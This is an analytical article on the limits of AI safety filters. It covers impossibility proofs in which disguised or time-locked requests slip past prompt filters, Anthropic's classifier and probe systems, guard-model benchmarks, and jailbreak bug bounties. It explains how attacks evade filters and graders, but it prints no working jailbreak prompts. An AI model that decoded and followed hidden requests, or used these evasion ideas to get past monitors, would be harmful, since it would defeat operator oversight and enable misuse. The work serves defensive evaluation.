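Operators want filters that are smaller and faster than the model, since every request has to pass through them. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that this difference in computing power can make harmful prompts undetectable to the filter. The proof uses time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic tool from the 1990s. Anyone can lock a message quickly, but opening it takes a set amount of computation that using many machines at once can't speed up.

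The version they use relies on repeated squaring. The maker multiplies two large primes to get n, picks a random number r and a number of steps t, and locks the message with a key derived from

r^(2^t) mod n,

which is the remainder after squaring r t times and dividing by n. Cryptographers assume that anyone who doesn't know the two primes has to do the t squarings one after another. The maker does know them and can use them to shorten the exponent. If n has 2,048 binary digits and t is a billion, the maker needs a few thousand multiplications and everyone else needs about a billion.

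The proof starts from a program that writes innocent prompts by choosing words at random, as language models do. The attacker uses the same program but replaces its random numbers with a puzzle that hides a request and looks just as random. The result reads like any other innocent prompt. The model recovers the puzzle from the words, solves it and follows the hidden request. The filter has to finish in far fewer than t steps, so it can't solve the puzzle. It also can't block the prompt for looking odd, because it would then block innocent prompts about as often.

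Ball and colleagues prove that if time-lock puzzles are as hard as cryptographers believe, there is a model that no fast prompt filter can protect. They do not prove this of every model. The model in the proof searches its prompts for hidden puzzles and follows the instructions it finds in them. They admit that such behaviour may be contrived, but reply that contrived weaknesses have become real before. Experts had considered a flaw in programs on the Ethereum blockchain a theoretical curiosity before an attacker used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016.

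Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes more direct evidence, an experiment in which researchers disguised requests so that the models could decode them but the filters could not. The method worked on Google Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok, so the weakness was not confined to an artificial model. According to the lead researcher, the method was so simple that it involved no actual cryptography. But a demonstration on three services in 2025 does not establish the "always" in the article's title, and an operator can make simple disguises harder to use by giving the filter more computing power.

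The theorem would not apply to a filter as powerful as the model. Ball and colleagues object that anyone who had such a filter could use it in place of the model, and would still have to make sure the filter was safe. This objection is good if the worry is that the model can't be trusted, but less convincing if the worry is a malicious user, because an operator could run a second copy of its own model as a filter and pay for the extra computation. Putting a fast filter in front of the second copy would cost less but wouldn't help here, since the fast filter would miss the hidden requests.

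The theorem also doesn't cover what happens inside the model. Once a model has decoded a hidden request, its refusal training may still lead it to decline, and a probe may detect the request's subject in its activations. Neither is certain to work, but the proof gives no reason to think they fail. Ball and colleagues conclude that safety requires access to the model's internals.

Other theorems in the paper cover stronger filters. If the attacker and the model share a secret key, even a filter with more computing power than the model can fail, provided it can't break standard cryptography. This could matter if somebody had tampered with the model. Filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them can also fail. The proof for these filters uses ideas from watermarking, which hides a mark in text that is meant to survive editing. If a watermark can survive the filter's edits, so can a hidden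 request.

A separate theorem covers output filters, but it requires that harm be very hard to recognize. Ball and colleagues construct answers whose harmfulness depends on the solution to a puzzle that no practical filter has time to solve. Their everyday example is a business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They say an output filter is trivial to build where harm is easy to judge. Plain instructions for making a known toxin are closer to that easy case, at least for a filter trained with expert help, so this theorem is less of a problem for weapons filters than the theorem about prompts.

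### Vassilev's proof

*Robust AI Security and Alignment* (Vassilev, 2026) makes the broadest claim, that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt, whatever the design of the AI system. Apostol Vassilev is a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). His proof adapts Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorem, which shows that a finite set of mathematical rules always leaves some true statements unproved. He uses a version that Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, which concerns the length of computer programs.

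The proof first shows that a policy blocks infinitely many prompts. Adding harmless words to any blocked prompt gives a longer one, which Vassilev assumes the policy also blocks. For any number n, the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n bits" is then true for infinitely many blocked prompts x, because only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer and each outputs at most one prompt.

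Suppose a checker (any system that verifies proofs) could confirm the statement for some x. A program could then search all blocked prompts and all possible proofs until the checker accepts a proof of the statement for one of the prompts, and output that prompt. The program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes little space (one million needs only 20 binary digits). For large n, the program is therefore shorter than n bits, yet it outputs a prompt that no program that short can output, which is a contradiction. So the checker can never confirm any of these statements, although infinitely many are true.

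The checker can't confirm how short a program can be and still output a prompt that the policy already blocks. Whether a harmful prompt gets through is a separate question, but Vassilev concludes from this limit that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy, without deriving the step. The theorem also applies to a policy that blocks every prompt, since that policy blocks infinitely many prompts, yet nothing gets past it. To rule out such cases, the proof would need a further premise, such as that the policy must allow a wide and open-ended range of useful requests.

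Vassilev also gives a version for real systems, which accept prompts only up to a maximum length. The number of possible prompts is then finite, so a complete list of which to block could exist in principle. Vassilev argues that no organization could check them all. This is certainly true, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^5,000,000 different prompts of a million tokens. But his argument is about how much work it would take to build a perfect filter, not about whether one could exist.

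Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive than his theorem. Human language is ambiguous, as in a question about how people break the encryption banks use, and it is hard to believe that a finite set of rules could cover every such ambiguity and still leave the system useful. Most useful filters therefore probably have some bypass, though the theorem doesn't prove it.

### From existence to cost

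A bypass can be certain to exist and still be too hard for anyone to find, so a proof that one exists reveals very little about how hard it is to find. Trying every key is certain to break a message encrypted with a 128-bit key, but at a trillion guesses a second it would take about ten billion billion years, and cryptographers have searched for decades without finding a practical shortcut through standard ciphers. Filters have nothing like this margin, and people keep finding shortcuts through them.

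Vassilev draws a similar conclusion. He notes that his proof doesn't give attackers a method, and in a June 2026 NIST statement he described the goal as reaching a point where "the cost of finding new exploits exceeds attackers' resources". He recommends that operators constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against each one they find, and prepare to limit the damage from successful attacks. He models this approach on ordinary software, where finding and using an unknown flaw has often taken a government's resources. He also warns that AI systems are harder to defend because they accept human language as input.

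The theorems can't show whether this goal is achievable, because that is an empirical question. Let D be the cost of discovering a bypass and B the most that an attacker can spend. Vassilev's condition is D > B, which holds more easily for a lone attacker than for a group. Ten people who each have $2,000 and share what they find can discover a bypass that costs $10,000. Reuse then lowers the cost of each harmful answer. If people get u harmful answers from a bypass before the operator closes it, the discovery cost per answer is D/u. A $10,000 bypass that yields 1,000 harmful answers costs $10 per answer, so fixing bypasses quickly can matter as much as making them hard to find.

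Testing the goal would start with measuring D. Paid red teaming and independent tests supply figures in hours and dollars, but Vassilev's strategy depends on how D changes over time, so a single figure is not enough. The next bypass should take longer to find if each fix removes one of a limited number of easy ones, but D will stay flat despite continued patching if language offers an endless supply of equally easy bypasses. To measure the change, equally skilled testers would have to attack successive versions of the same filter, and the results would have to include the time spent by those who failed. Testers would also need to check whether the updates had merely made the filter block more harmless requests.

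Researchers would also need to know how long a bypass keeps working, how many people use it in that time, and whether it works on other companies' systems. According to Vassilev, once hackers find a flaw in one company's system, somebody soon exploits the same weakness in another. B is the hardest quantity to measure. Red teaming budgets show what companies will pay to find a bypass, but a criminal gang may be able to afford a very different amount, and someone who wants to cause mass harm may keep spending long after a profit-seeking criminal would have stopped.

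The other proofs suggest more specific tests. To test mosaic prompts, researchers could give novices and experts the same set of permitted answers and see who can assemble a working whole, using a harmless task in place of a weapon. To test Ball and colleagues' result, researchers could send the same disguised requests to one model behind filters of increasing size, hold the false positive rate constant, and see how much computing power a filter needs to catch most of the requests.

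## Experiments that run the same attacks with and without a filter

A controlled experiment can measure the share of real attacks that a filter stops, which the proofs do not estimate. Researchers send the same attacks to a model with the filter off and then with it on. The model and its refusal training stay the same, so any fall in the success rate comes from the filter.

Testing a system only with its filter on can't show how much the filter contributed, because an attack may also fail when the model refuses or can't answer correctly. FAR.AI argues in *Mind the Mitigation Gap* (2025) that companies should report results both before and after they add safeguards. In its figures for older models, OpenAI's o1 answered 70–75% of a set of chemistry questions correctly and Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 45%, yet both complied with fewer than 15% of dangerous chemistry requests. The low compliance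 rate mattered more for o1 because it was more capable at chemistry.

Testing the filter alone also doesn't show how many attacks would succeed against the model and filter together. Suppose a model answers 20% of a set of attacks, and a filter misses 10% of the same set. The share that succeeds could be anywhere from 0%, if the model refuses everything the filter misses, to 10%, if it answers everything the filter misses. It would be 2% if the two were unrelated. Researchers have to run the model and the filter together to measure the actual rate.

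### From written rules to classifiers

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic built the first version of its filters. The process starts with a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language. For chemical weapons, the harmful categories include acquiring, producing and dispersing the most tightly controlled chemicals, and the harmless ones include school chemistry, food preservation and cleaning products.

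A language model without refusal training then writes requests in every category, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. To add variety, the researchers translate the examples, reword them, and rewrite them in the style of known jailbreaks. They also add ordinary harmless requests from contractors. They then train an input classifier and an output classifier on all of this data. If a new threat appears, they can change the rules and generate new training data without collecting real examples of misuse.

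Including examples generated from the harmless rules improved the classifiers' robustness by over 40% in one experiment. A classifier that confuses school chemistry with weapons chemistry needs a high threshold to keep false positives down, so it misses more attacks.

The input classifier also learns to block attempts to set up a code with the model, regardless of what the code conceals. This partly addresses the problem of disguised answers in Glukhov and colleagues' theorem.

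The output classifier has a harder job, because it has to decide whether to stop an answer before the answer is complete. At each token t it produces a score sₜ, its estimate of the probability that the finished answer will be harmful. During training, the researchers grade it on

(1 − ω)·sₜ + ω·max(s₁, …, sₜ),

where ω rises from 0 to 1 over the first three quarters of training. The maximum matches real use, because a single score above the threshold ends the answer. But training on the maximum alone can be unstable, since each answer then corrects the classifier at only one token. Starting with the individual scores avoids this.

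### The January 2025 test

Sharma and colleagues tested chemical-weapons classifiers, built from the smaller model Claude 3.5 Haiku, on the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to Anthropic's announcement of the work (2025), the test used 10,000 synthetic jailbreak prompts. The classifiers reduced the share of prompts that succeeded from 86% to 4.4%. They let through about one in twenty of the attacks that the model would otherwise have answered (4.4/86).

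An attack counted as a success only if the answer covered at least 25% of the topics found in an unrestricted model's answers, including at least two distinct harmful topics. Model judges also had to confirm that the answer was not a refusal and that it addressed the original question. Before these checks, a language model translated any coded answer into plain English. This is a fairly lenient standard, so some of the 4.4% may have been of little use to an attacker.

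The 86% success rate applies only to attacks that had a good chance of working, not to jailbreaks in general, because the researchers had discarded prompts that failed to get a harmful answer from a model without refusal training.

Sharma and colleagues calculated their 95% confidence intervals as if each prompt were an independent trial. With 10,000 prompts, the intervals are about 85.3% to 86.7% without the classifiers and 4.0% to 4.8% with them. They describe the prompts in this comparison as held out, meaning that the prompts used techniques absent from the augmented training data, but they put the held-out set at 5,681 prompts. Using that number would widen the second interval only slightly, to between 3.9% and 4.9%. The real uncertainty is greater because all the prompts targeted the same ten questions and many shared techniques. If one technique gets past the classifiers, many prompts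 built from it probably will too.

The main test also scored complete answers, but a real user sees the text as it arrives. In a separate check on 10,000 attempts, the output classifier stopped 117 answers only after they had given harmful information.

Refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, or 19 conversations, in a random sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations. Anthropic notes that the increase was not statistically significant. But if both rates came from the same conversations, the increase was real, because adding a filter can only add refusals. The sample was too small to measure the increase precisely, and a 95% interval for a count of 19 in 5,000 runs from about 0.2 to 0.6 percentage points.

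The rate was much higher in chemistry than on average. The classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of chemistry conversations from WildChat that the model had not refused. They also blocked 26% of the chemistry questions in GPQA, a benchmark of graduate-level science questions, but only 1.5% of those in MMLU, an easier one. Larger classifiers made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness, which suggests that the smaller ones had too little knowledge of chemistry.

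The classifiers also added 23.7% to the compute needed to run the model. Sharma and colleagues estimated this from Anthropic's prices and a sample of 1,000 real exchanges. The average request was about 19,300 tokens long and the average answer about 600, so nearly all of the extra compute went to the input classifier reading long requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, prompted to act as the filter without special training, needed more compute, refused more harmless conversations and stopped fewer attacks.

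Another experiment added safeguards one at a time and tested them on a sample of prompts that human attackers had written. The attacks succeeded about 16% of the time on a model with no refusal training and 14% with refusal training. Adding an input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The success rate was low even without safeguards, probably because the attackers had changed the meaning of the questions to get past the filters. These classifiers were an early prototype that refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which no company could accept in a product. An improved version refused about 1.74% and stopped more of the same attacks, but the attackers had not written them to beat that version.

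### The 2026 successor

In further testing, attackers got past the separate input and output classifiers by scattering a harmful request among harmless material and having the model disguise its answer. The disguises also made the model less accurate. When Cunningham and colleagues tried two such attacks on Claude Opus 4 with multiple-choice science questions, its accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with the first and 49% with the second. Guessing among four options would score 25%, so the first attack removed most of the model's advantage over guessing and the second removed about half.

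The solution was the exchange classifier, which is the old input classifier extended to score the answer together with the request. It is larger than the output classifier it replaced, so filtering took 50% more compute.

A two-stage cascade then reduced the compute needed. A small classifier screens all traffic and passes about 10% to a larger one, which determines whether to block it. The small classifier uses about a third as much compute per input, so it accounts for 0.33/(0.33 + 0.10), or roughly 77%, of the total. Any further large reduction therefore had to come from the first stage.

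The last change replaced the small classifier with a probe on the model's internal activity. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the saving with Google's open Gemma models. A probe that reads every layer of the 27-billion-parameter model needs about 377,000 operations per token, while running a separate 4-billion-parameter classifier takes about 8 billion, some 21,000 times as many. In the final system the probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines their raw scores:

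z = 0.55·z(probe) + 0.45·z(classifier).

| Version | Filtering compute (earlier system = 100) | Serious bypasses per million red-team queries | Refusals on live traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage cascade | 27.8 | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 5.1 | 0.050% |

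Cunningham and colleagues report a 40-fold saving in compute relative to the exchange classifier, which uses the most compute of the four. The saving relative to the earlier system is about 29-fold. Anthropic puts the added compute at about 1% of that needed to run Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 filters on the model they protected.

The 0.05% refusal rate comes from a month of live Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, which the filter scored in "shadow" mode, without acting on it. Anthropic describes this rate as an 87% drop from the original classifiers' 0.38%, but the drop is only about a third from the 0.073% that the table lists for Anthropic's later version of the same two-classifier design. The exchange classifier and the cascade both had lower refusal rates than the final system. The probe also flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did,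 so scientists may notice the filter more than other users do.

The bypass rates are much weaker evidence than the compute figures. They come from human red teaming, in which a bypass counted as serious if it got answers to more than five of eight target questions. The earlier system had 13 serious bypasses in 695,000 queries, and the final system had one in 198,000 queries. If the two systems were equally easy to break, a result at least this favourable to the final system would still occur by chance about 15% of the time. The attackers also invented new attacks for each version, and the target questions and rewards changed during testing, so the two systems did not face the same attacks.

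Cunningham and colleagues compared filters on about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work was not used in training, with the same 0.1% refusal target for every filter. The probe alone let about 1.4% of attacks succeed. It did better than the small classifier from the cascade and almost as well as the larger one, and combining the probe with the larger classifier worked best. They chose the weights for each combination using the test data, which inflates the result, but equal weights worked nearly as well.

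### What a second filter adds

Suppose two filters each miss 10% of attacks, and an attack fails if either filter blocks it. If their errors are independent, the second filter misses 10% of what gets past the first, and 1% of all attacks get through. If half of what passes the first also passes the second, 5% get through. In general,

P(both miss) = P(first misses) × P(second misses, given that the first missed).

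The formula should use the second filter's miss rate on attacks that fooled the first filter, which are often the hardest ones, rather than its ordinary miss rate. In Sharma and colleagues' layer-by-layer experiment, adding the output classifier cut the attack success rate from 2% to 0.5%, so about a quarter of the attacks that succeeded against the input classifier alone also got past the output classifier.

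Filters trained on the same data in the same way are likely to miss the same attacks. Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on the same kinds of examples as their separate classifiers, but it reads the model's activations instead of the text. On the jailbreak attempts, the probe's scores correlated less with a separate classifier's scores than two separate classifiers' scores did with each other. This probably explains why adding the probe helped more than adding another text classifier. A weaker filter can therefore be the better addition if it makes different mistakes.

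Stacking filters can also increase false positives. If two filters each block 0.1% of harmless requests and either can block alone, together they block between 0.1% and 0.2%. A fair comparison would lower a single filter's threshold until it blocks as many harmless requests as the pair. Otherwise, some of the apparent benefit of stacking comes from blocking more requests overall.

A cascade, by contrast, blocks an exchange only if the first stage flags it and the second stage agrees. Two stages that each miss 10% of attacks together miss 19% if their errors are independent, and 10% if they miss exactly the same attacks. The first stage therefore needs a very low miss rate. If it misses 1% and the second still misses 10%, the total is about 11%.

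### Filters that anyone can use

Constitutional classifiers protect Anthropic's own models, and other companies can't buy them separately. A business that builds a chatbot usually has to pick a guard model, which is a filter that works with any language model, or have a general-purpose model do the checking. Filtering methods vary widely. *SoK* (2025), a survey of jailbreak guardrails, cites some that use a model's hidden states and others that use text embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning.

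*The bitter lesson of misuse detection* (2025) reported results from BELLS, a public benchmark for such filters. General models with the simplest possible prompt consistently did better than specialized commercial products, and none of the five products tested was good enough for high-stakes use.

*BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), a newer version of the benchmark, compared 33 systems from 17 developers and found a more mixed result. On plain harmful requests, the best specialized filters have caught up with general models. Qwen3Guard, a guard model with 8 billion parameters, caught 94.9% of them and flagged none of the 300 harmless requests, taking about a fifth of a second per request. The best general model caught 93.5%, which was not a statistically significant difference, and took nearly four times as long. Zero false positives in 300 requests is consistent with a true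 rate of up to 1%, ten times the target that Cunningham and colleagues set for their filters.

Jailbreaks were much harder for the specialized filters, mainly because they flagged so many harmless requests.

| System | Type | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless requests flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | Specialized | 95.3% | 81.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | General | 90.5% | 15.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | General | 86.4% | 12.5% |
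| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | General | 77.7% | 14.4% |
| Ministral 14B | General | 68.3% | 9.7% |

The harmless requests in this test were innocent questions written in the style of a jailbreak. Lakera Guard seems to have reacted to the style, while the general models reacted more to the question. Ordinary users seldom write that way, so an operator might reasonably want to block anything that looks like a jailbreak, and the 81.9% is a poor guide to how often the filter would wrongly block them. But if the filter reacts to style, the 95.3% mostly measures how well it recognizes familiar styles. Of the 19 systems, 17 caught fewer than half of the attempts that used one form of visual disguise.

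Newer and larger general models mostly flagged fewer harmless requests, but they rarely caught more attacks, and GPT-5.4 caught fewer than GPT-5.2. A company therefore can't assume that upgrading the model behind its filter will make the filter harder to bypass.

Waibl and colleagues also found a problem that could affect any test that uses synthetic data. In their first run, a small model from the French company Mistral scored about 97%, well ahead of the other systems, but another Mistral model had written the synthetic test requests. After a different model paraphrased those requests, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores barely moved. Anthropic trained its classifiers on text from its own models and tested them on prompts that were partly machine-written, so a similar effect may have helped them, though probably not enough to explain a fall from 86% to 4.4%.

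These benchmarks measure only the filter's detection, so they don't show how many attacks would succeed against the whole service. The Artificial Analysis Safety Index of December 2026 comes closer to measuring this, because it tests commercial models through their developers' own services, with whatever filters those services use. It tests open models locally, without any safety classifiers. This is realistic, since anyone who downloads a model can leave the filter out, but a gap between a commercial model and an open one could then come from the filter, the model's training or both.

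Artificial Analysis also distinguishes refusals by the service from refusals by the model. This distinction shows which layer stopped a request, but not how much protection each layer adds. Suppose a service blocks 60 of 100 harmful requests before they reach the model, and the model refuses 35 of the other 40. If the model would also have refused 55 of the 60 blocked requests, the filter prevented only five harmful requests from succeeding. To measure what the filter adds, a tester has to send the same requests to the model without it, which outsiders usually can't do with a commercial service.

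### When attackers adapt

Defences tested only on fixed attacks have often done far worse against attackers who adapt. The January 2025 test and the one by Waibl and colleagues both used a fixed set of attacks. Waibl and colleagues left out conversations that develop over several messages and attacks that a program optimizes against a particular target.

The 4.4% is therefore the share of a particular collection of attacks that got through. It is good evidence that the classifiers stop most people who copy known techniques, and it allows a fair comparison between filters tested on the same collection. It doesn't measure the chance that a skilled attacker will eventually succeed. Poor results on a fixed test are more informative, because an attacker who can adapt will do at least as well as one who can't.

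The calculation for stacked filters also becomes unreliable when attackers adapt. The 1% and 5% in the earlier example are averages over a fixed set of attacks, but an attacker who finds one technique that gets past both filters can use it every time. Adding a filter then helps mainly by making such techniques rarer and harder to find.

In the January 2025 experiment with classifiers, no single technique that Sharma and colleagues collected got answers to all ten questions. The following month, Anthropic invited the public to attack a model protected by these classifiers, and within a week one team found a universal jailbreak.

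## Experiments with paid human attackers

A bug bounty pays outsiders who find and report flaws in a system. Anthropic has run several to test its filters, and the testers could adapt their attacks as they learned.

### The prototype bounty

Sharma and colleagues published the first results in January 2025. They ran the programme with HackerOne, which manages bug bounties, and chose 405 people from 800 applicants for their available time, experience and ethical judgment. The group included academics, professional red teamers and newcomers. Of the participants, 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times.

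Over two months, the testers tried to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They could earn up to $15,000 for a report, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half as high on the rubric as a typical answer from a model without safeguards. For most of the programme, testers learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. They also received a description of the filter system.

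None of the 113 reports answered all ten questions, and nine answered more than six. When Sharma and colleagues required as much detail as the model without safeguards gave, no report answered more than five, and no tester answered more than six across all their reports.

One reported attack initially seemed to succeed, but it relied on a software error that let through up to 128 tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Sharma and colleagues didn't count it because the classifier had worked. That is fair in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker would still have gotten the answers.

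The "over 3,000 hours" of testing that Anthropic usually cites is a cautious figure. Sharma and colleagues estimated the time from usage logs, calibrated against hours that testers reported in a survey. Their mean estimate was 4,720 hours, with a 90% interval from 3,242 to 7,417. They warn that the self-reports may have made the estimate too high.

A universal jailbreak could still take less than 4,720 hours to find, even though testers found none in that time. If every hour of testing has the same chance of producing one, the bound for failed attempts also applies to hours. Dividing the total by three gives the shortest average time that the result can't rule out at 95% confidence, which is about 1,600 hours on the mean estimate and 1,100 on the low one. The nine partial successes took an average of about 520 hours each.

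The prototype tested in the bounty refused about 44% of ordinary traffic, including many harmless requests. The bounty therefore shows only that a filter that refuses this much can be very hard to break. It was still unclear whether a usable filter could hold up as well.

### The public demonstration

Anthropic ran a public test from 3 to 10 February 2025. Anyone could try to get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical weapons from a guarded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one level at a time. An automated grader compared each answer with one from a model without safeguards. Anthropic offered no prize at first, but on 5 February it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

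Anthropic counted 339 participants, more than 300,000 messages and about 3,700 hours of work. Its chart also shows 339 people passing the first level, so the count probably leaves out anyone who didn't pass it. Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh days.

The number of universal jailbreaks they found depends on the definition. Anthropic accepted one, from a team of two. It called another borderline because the attacker had to supply parts of the answer to pass the last question and make substantial changes for some others. The remaining two participants got all eight answers, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of a universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four a total of $55,000.

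Anthropic later wrote that a "bug bounty program" had found one universal jailbreak in the first generation of classifiers. The prototype bounty found none, so Anthropic was most likely referring to the public demonstration, which found one and also paid prizes.

The total effort was 3,700 hours per universal jailbreak, 1,850 if the borderline one counts, and 925 per participant who got every answer. The 925-hour figure is the most relevant to an attacker who needs eight answers and doesn't care how many techniques it takes. The 3,700-hour figure matters more if the technique spreads, but it is very uncertain because it is based on only one universal jailbreak. The 95% interval for the average time runs from about 660 hours to more than 100,000.

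If Anthropic had closed the demonstration after five days, it could have reported that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Assuming the testers spread their effort evenly, they would have spent about 2,600 hours by then, not far below the low estimate of hours spent on the prototype bounty.

### Bounties for later systems

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) announced an invitation-only bounty that paid up to $25,000 for a verified universal jailbreak of an updated version of its classifiers. Testers attacked Claude 3.7 Sonnet until 18 May and then moved to a new programme on Claude Opus 4. People from an earlier bounty took part from the start, so at least some testers already knew how to attack such a system.

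The announcement came before there were any results. Cunningham and colleagues later reported on bounties that probably include these two, because the models are the same. Separate input and output classifiers protected Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and an exchange classifier protected Claude Opus 4. Testers again had eight questions about weapons and had to get answers at least half as detailed as those from a model without safeguards. The top prize ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the campaign.

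Four jailbreaks got all eight questions answered despite the separate classifiers, and the people who found them reported working an average of 27 hours. Only one jailbreak did the same against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. Anthropic's count of one universal jailbreak therefore understates how often people have broken the design with separate classifiers.

Testers made about 198,000 attempts to bypass the successor that combines a probe with a classifier, over an estimated 1,736 hours. They found one serious bypass, which got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions. No attack produced answers to all eight that were even half as detailed as an undefended model's.

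The one serious bypass took its finder 30 hours, but all the testers together spent 1,736 hours. Cunningham and colleagues give total hours only for this system, whose testers sent about 114 queries an hour. The estimates for earlier systems in the last column of the table are rough because they assume that testers worked at the same pace.

| System | Queries | Serious bypasses | Jailbreaks that answered all eight questions at half detail | Estimated hours per serious bypass |
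|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 4 | 470 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 1 | 990 |
| Two-stage cascade | 569,000 | 5 | Only the full-detail result is available: none | 1,000 |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 198,000 | 1 | 0 | 1,740 |

Attackers found only one serious bypass in the last system, so the true average could be as low as about 310 hours per serious bypass. They found no universal jailbreaks, but that rules out only an average below about 580 hours per universal jailbreak. It doesn't show that the successor is harder to break completely than the system in the public demonstration.

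Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards for the last two systems, raising them for universal jailbreaks and cutting them for narrower ones. A tester who could get answers to only six of the eight questions then had less reason to report the attack, although it would still have counted as a serious bypass. The count could therefore have fallen even if the filter had not improved.

Other changes should have helped the attackers. They received sample questions with their rubrics and no longer had to use credits to query the model. Anthropic also replaced four of the eight questions, which could have moved the results in either direction because the questions varied widely in difficulty. In the prototype bounty, attackers succeeded on the hardest question in only four reports and on the easiest in more than 30.

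Cunningham and colleagues also point out that the successor had the longest minimum discovery time, at 30 hours. This comparison favours systems with few findings, because the quickest of 13 discoveries will usually be quicker than a single discovery, even if the systems are equally hard to break. Cunningham and colleagues acknowledge that the measure depends on the amount of testing, and use bypasses per query as their main measure.

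### Claude Fable 5 before launch

Claude Fable 5 needed a different kind of test because its new filters also had to block help with cyberattacks. The trade publication SecurityWeek reported that an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours before the June 2026 launch. By the calculation used for the earlier bounties, 1,000 hours without a finding is compatible with an average of one universal jailbreak about every 330 hours.

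Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* gives a larger figure of "thousands of hours in total". That total covers work by the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own staff, so it is not a measure of the bounty. None of them had found a universal jailbreak by then. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) concludes that breaking the cybersecurity safeguards is "extremely difficult (though not impossible)".

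This result is hard to compare with those from the weapons bounties, where a jailbreak had to get the model to answer a fixed list of questions. For Fable 5, Anthropic describes a universal jailbreak as a method that bypasses the safeguards very broadly and unlocks a wide range of cyber capabilities. A technique that unlocked only a few kinds of attack would not meet that definition, even if those were the ones a criminal wanted.

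As with the 2025 prototype, some of Fable 5's robustness came from blocking many harmless requests. Soon after the launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken the model, but Anthropic disputed the claim, according to SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak*.

### What the prizes reward

Bounties pay most participants little for their time. The prototype programme paid out $95,000, almost $3,000 of it for answering surveys. The rest comes to about $19 per estimated hour of work. The public demonstration paid about $15 an hour, nearly all of it to people who could not have known they would win.

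The reward is even lower for an average tester seeking a universal jailbreak. At 3,700 hours per jailbreak, a $20,000 prize works out to $5.40 an hour. But someone who expects to need only 100 hours would earn $350 an hour from a $35,000 prize. The money is therefore an incentive mainly for people who think they are much better than average, while others presumably take part for interest or recognition. A bounty may attract some very good attackers this way, but there is no way to tell whether the best ones took part.

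Some real attackers would value a jailbreak at far more than $35,000. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their bounty paid testers in full for an answer half as detailed as an unguarded model's, so testers had no financial reason to look for a more powerful attack. In the later campaigns, Anthropic added a 5% bonus for each answer that was at least 75% as detailed as the unguarded model's.

Prizes can also make a filter seem weaker than it is, because testers can earn money for answers that wouldn't give a poisoner a working procedure. The best attacks on the prototype mostly exploited the grading. Testers reworded questions until they seemed harmless, or got very long answers that picked up rubric points through their length. Sharma and colleagues believe that many of these answers were much less useful than their scores implied.

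To connect their results to real harm, Sharma and colleagues model a weapon project as a series of steps. Based on their most successful tester, they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The chance of getting detailed answers at every step of a ten-step project would then be 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. They use the model to argue that the filters could reduce uplift by several orders of magnitude for long projects.

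They present this model as an illustration, and it explains why partial success may not be enough. But it treats the steps as independent, while one good technique can work at every step. The four participants who passed all eight levels of the public demonstration had in effect a 100% chance on those questions. The model's reassuring result holds only as long as nobody willing to use such a technique finds one.

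### Whether testers report what they find

After a tester reports a jailbreak, the company can train its filters to block it, so the tester usually can't use it again. A skilled tester may prefer to save the technique for a later contest. In hindsight, waiting could have earned a tester more money, since Anthropic's top prize rose from $15,000 to $25,000 and then to $35,000. Others may want to publish the technique themselves or sell it.

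The form of the prize affects whether and how soon testers submit their findings. The public demonstration offered a prize only to the first person to reach each goal, which gave people a good reason to submit quickly. Once somebody had won, the others had no promised reward, although Anthropic later decided to pay the two runners-up. A bounty that pays for every valid report still rewards testers after the first success, but it gives them less reason to hurry.

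Testers can't easily hold back a technique once they have used it on the bounty system, because Anthropic logs their attempts and can grade them whether or not they submit a report. But the logs would not show a technique that someone already knew and never tried there. We can't tell from the published results how many people held one back this way, so "none found" means that nobody showed Anthropic one.

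Anthropic has taken some steps to learn about techniques that people would not submit as their own work. Since May 2025, it has also accepted reports of universal jailbreaks that people find on public platforms, if the jailbreaks elicit information about biological threats. One of the stated aims of its standing bounty is to give people one legitimate channel for such reports. These reports can reveal a technique that has started to circulate, but not one that a small group keeps to itself.

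### Feedback, bans and access

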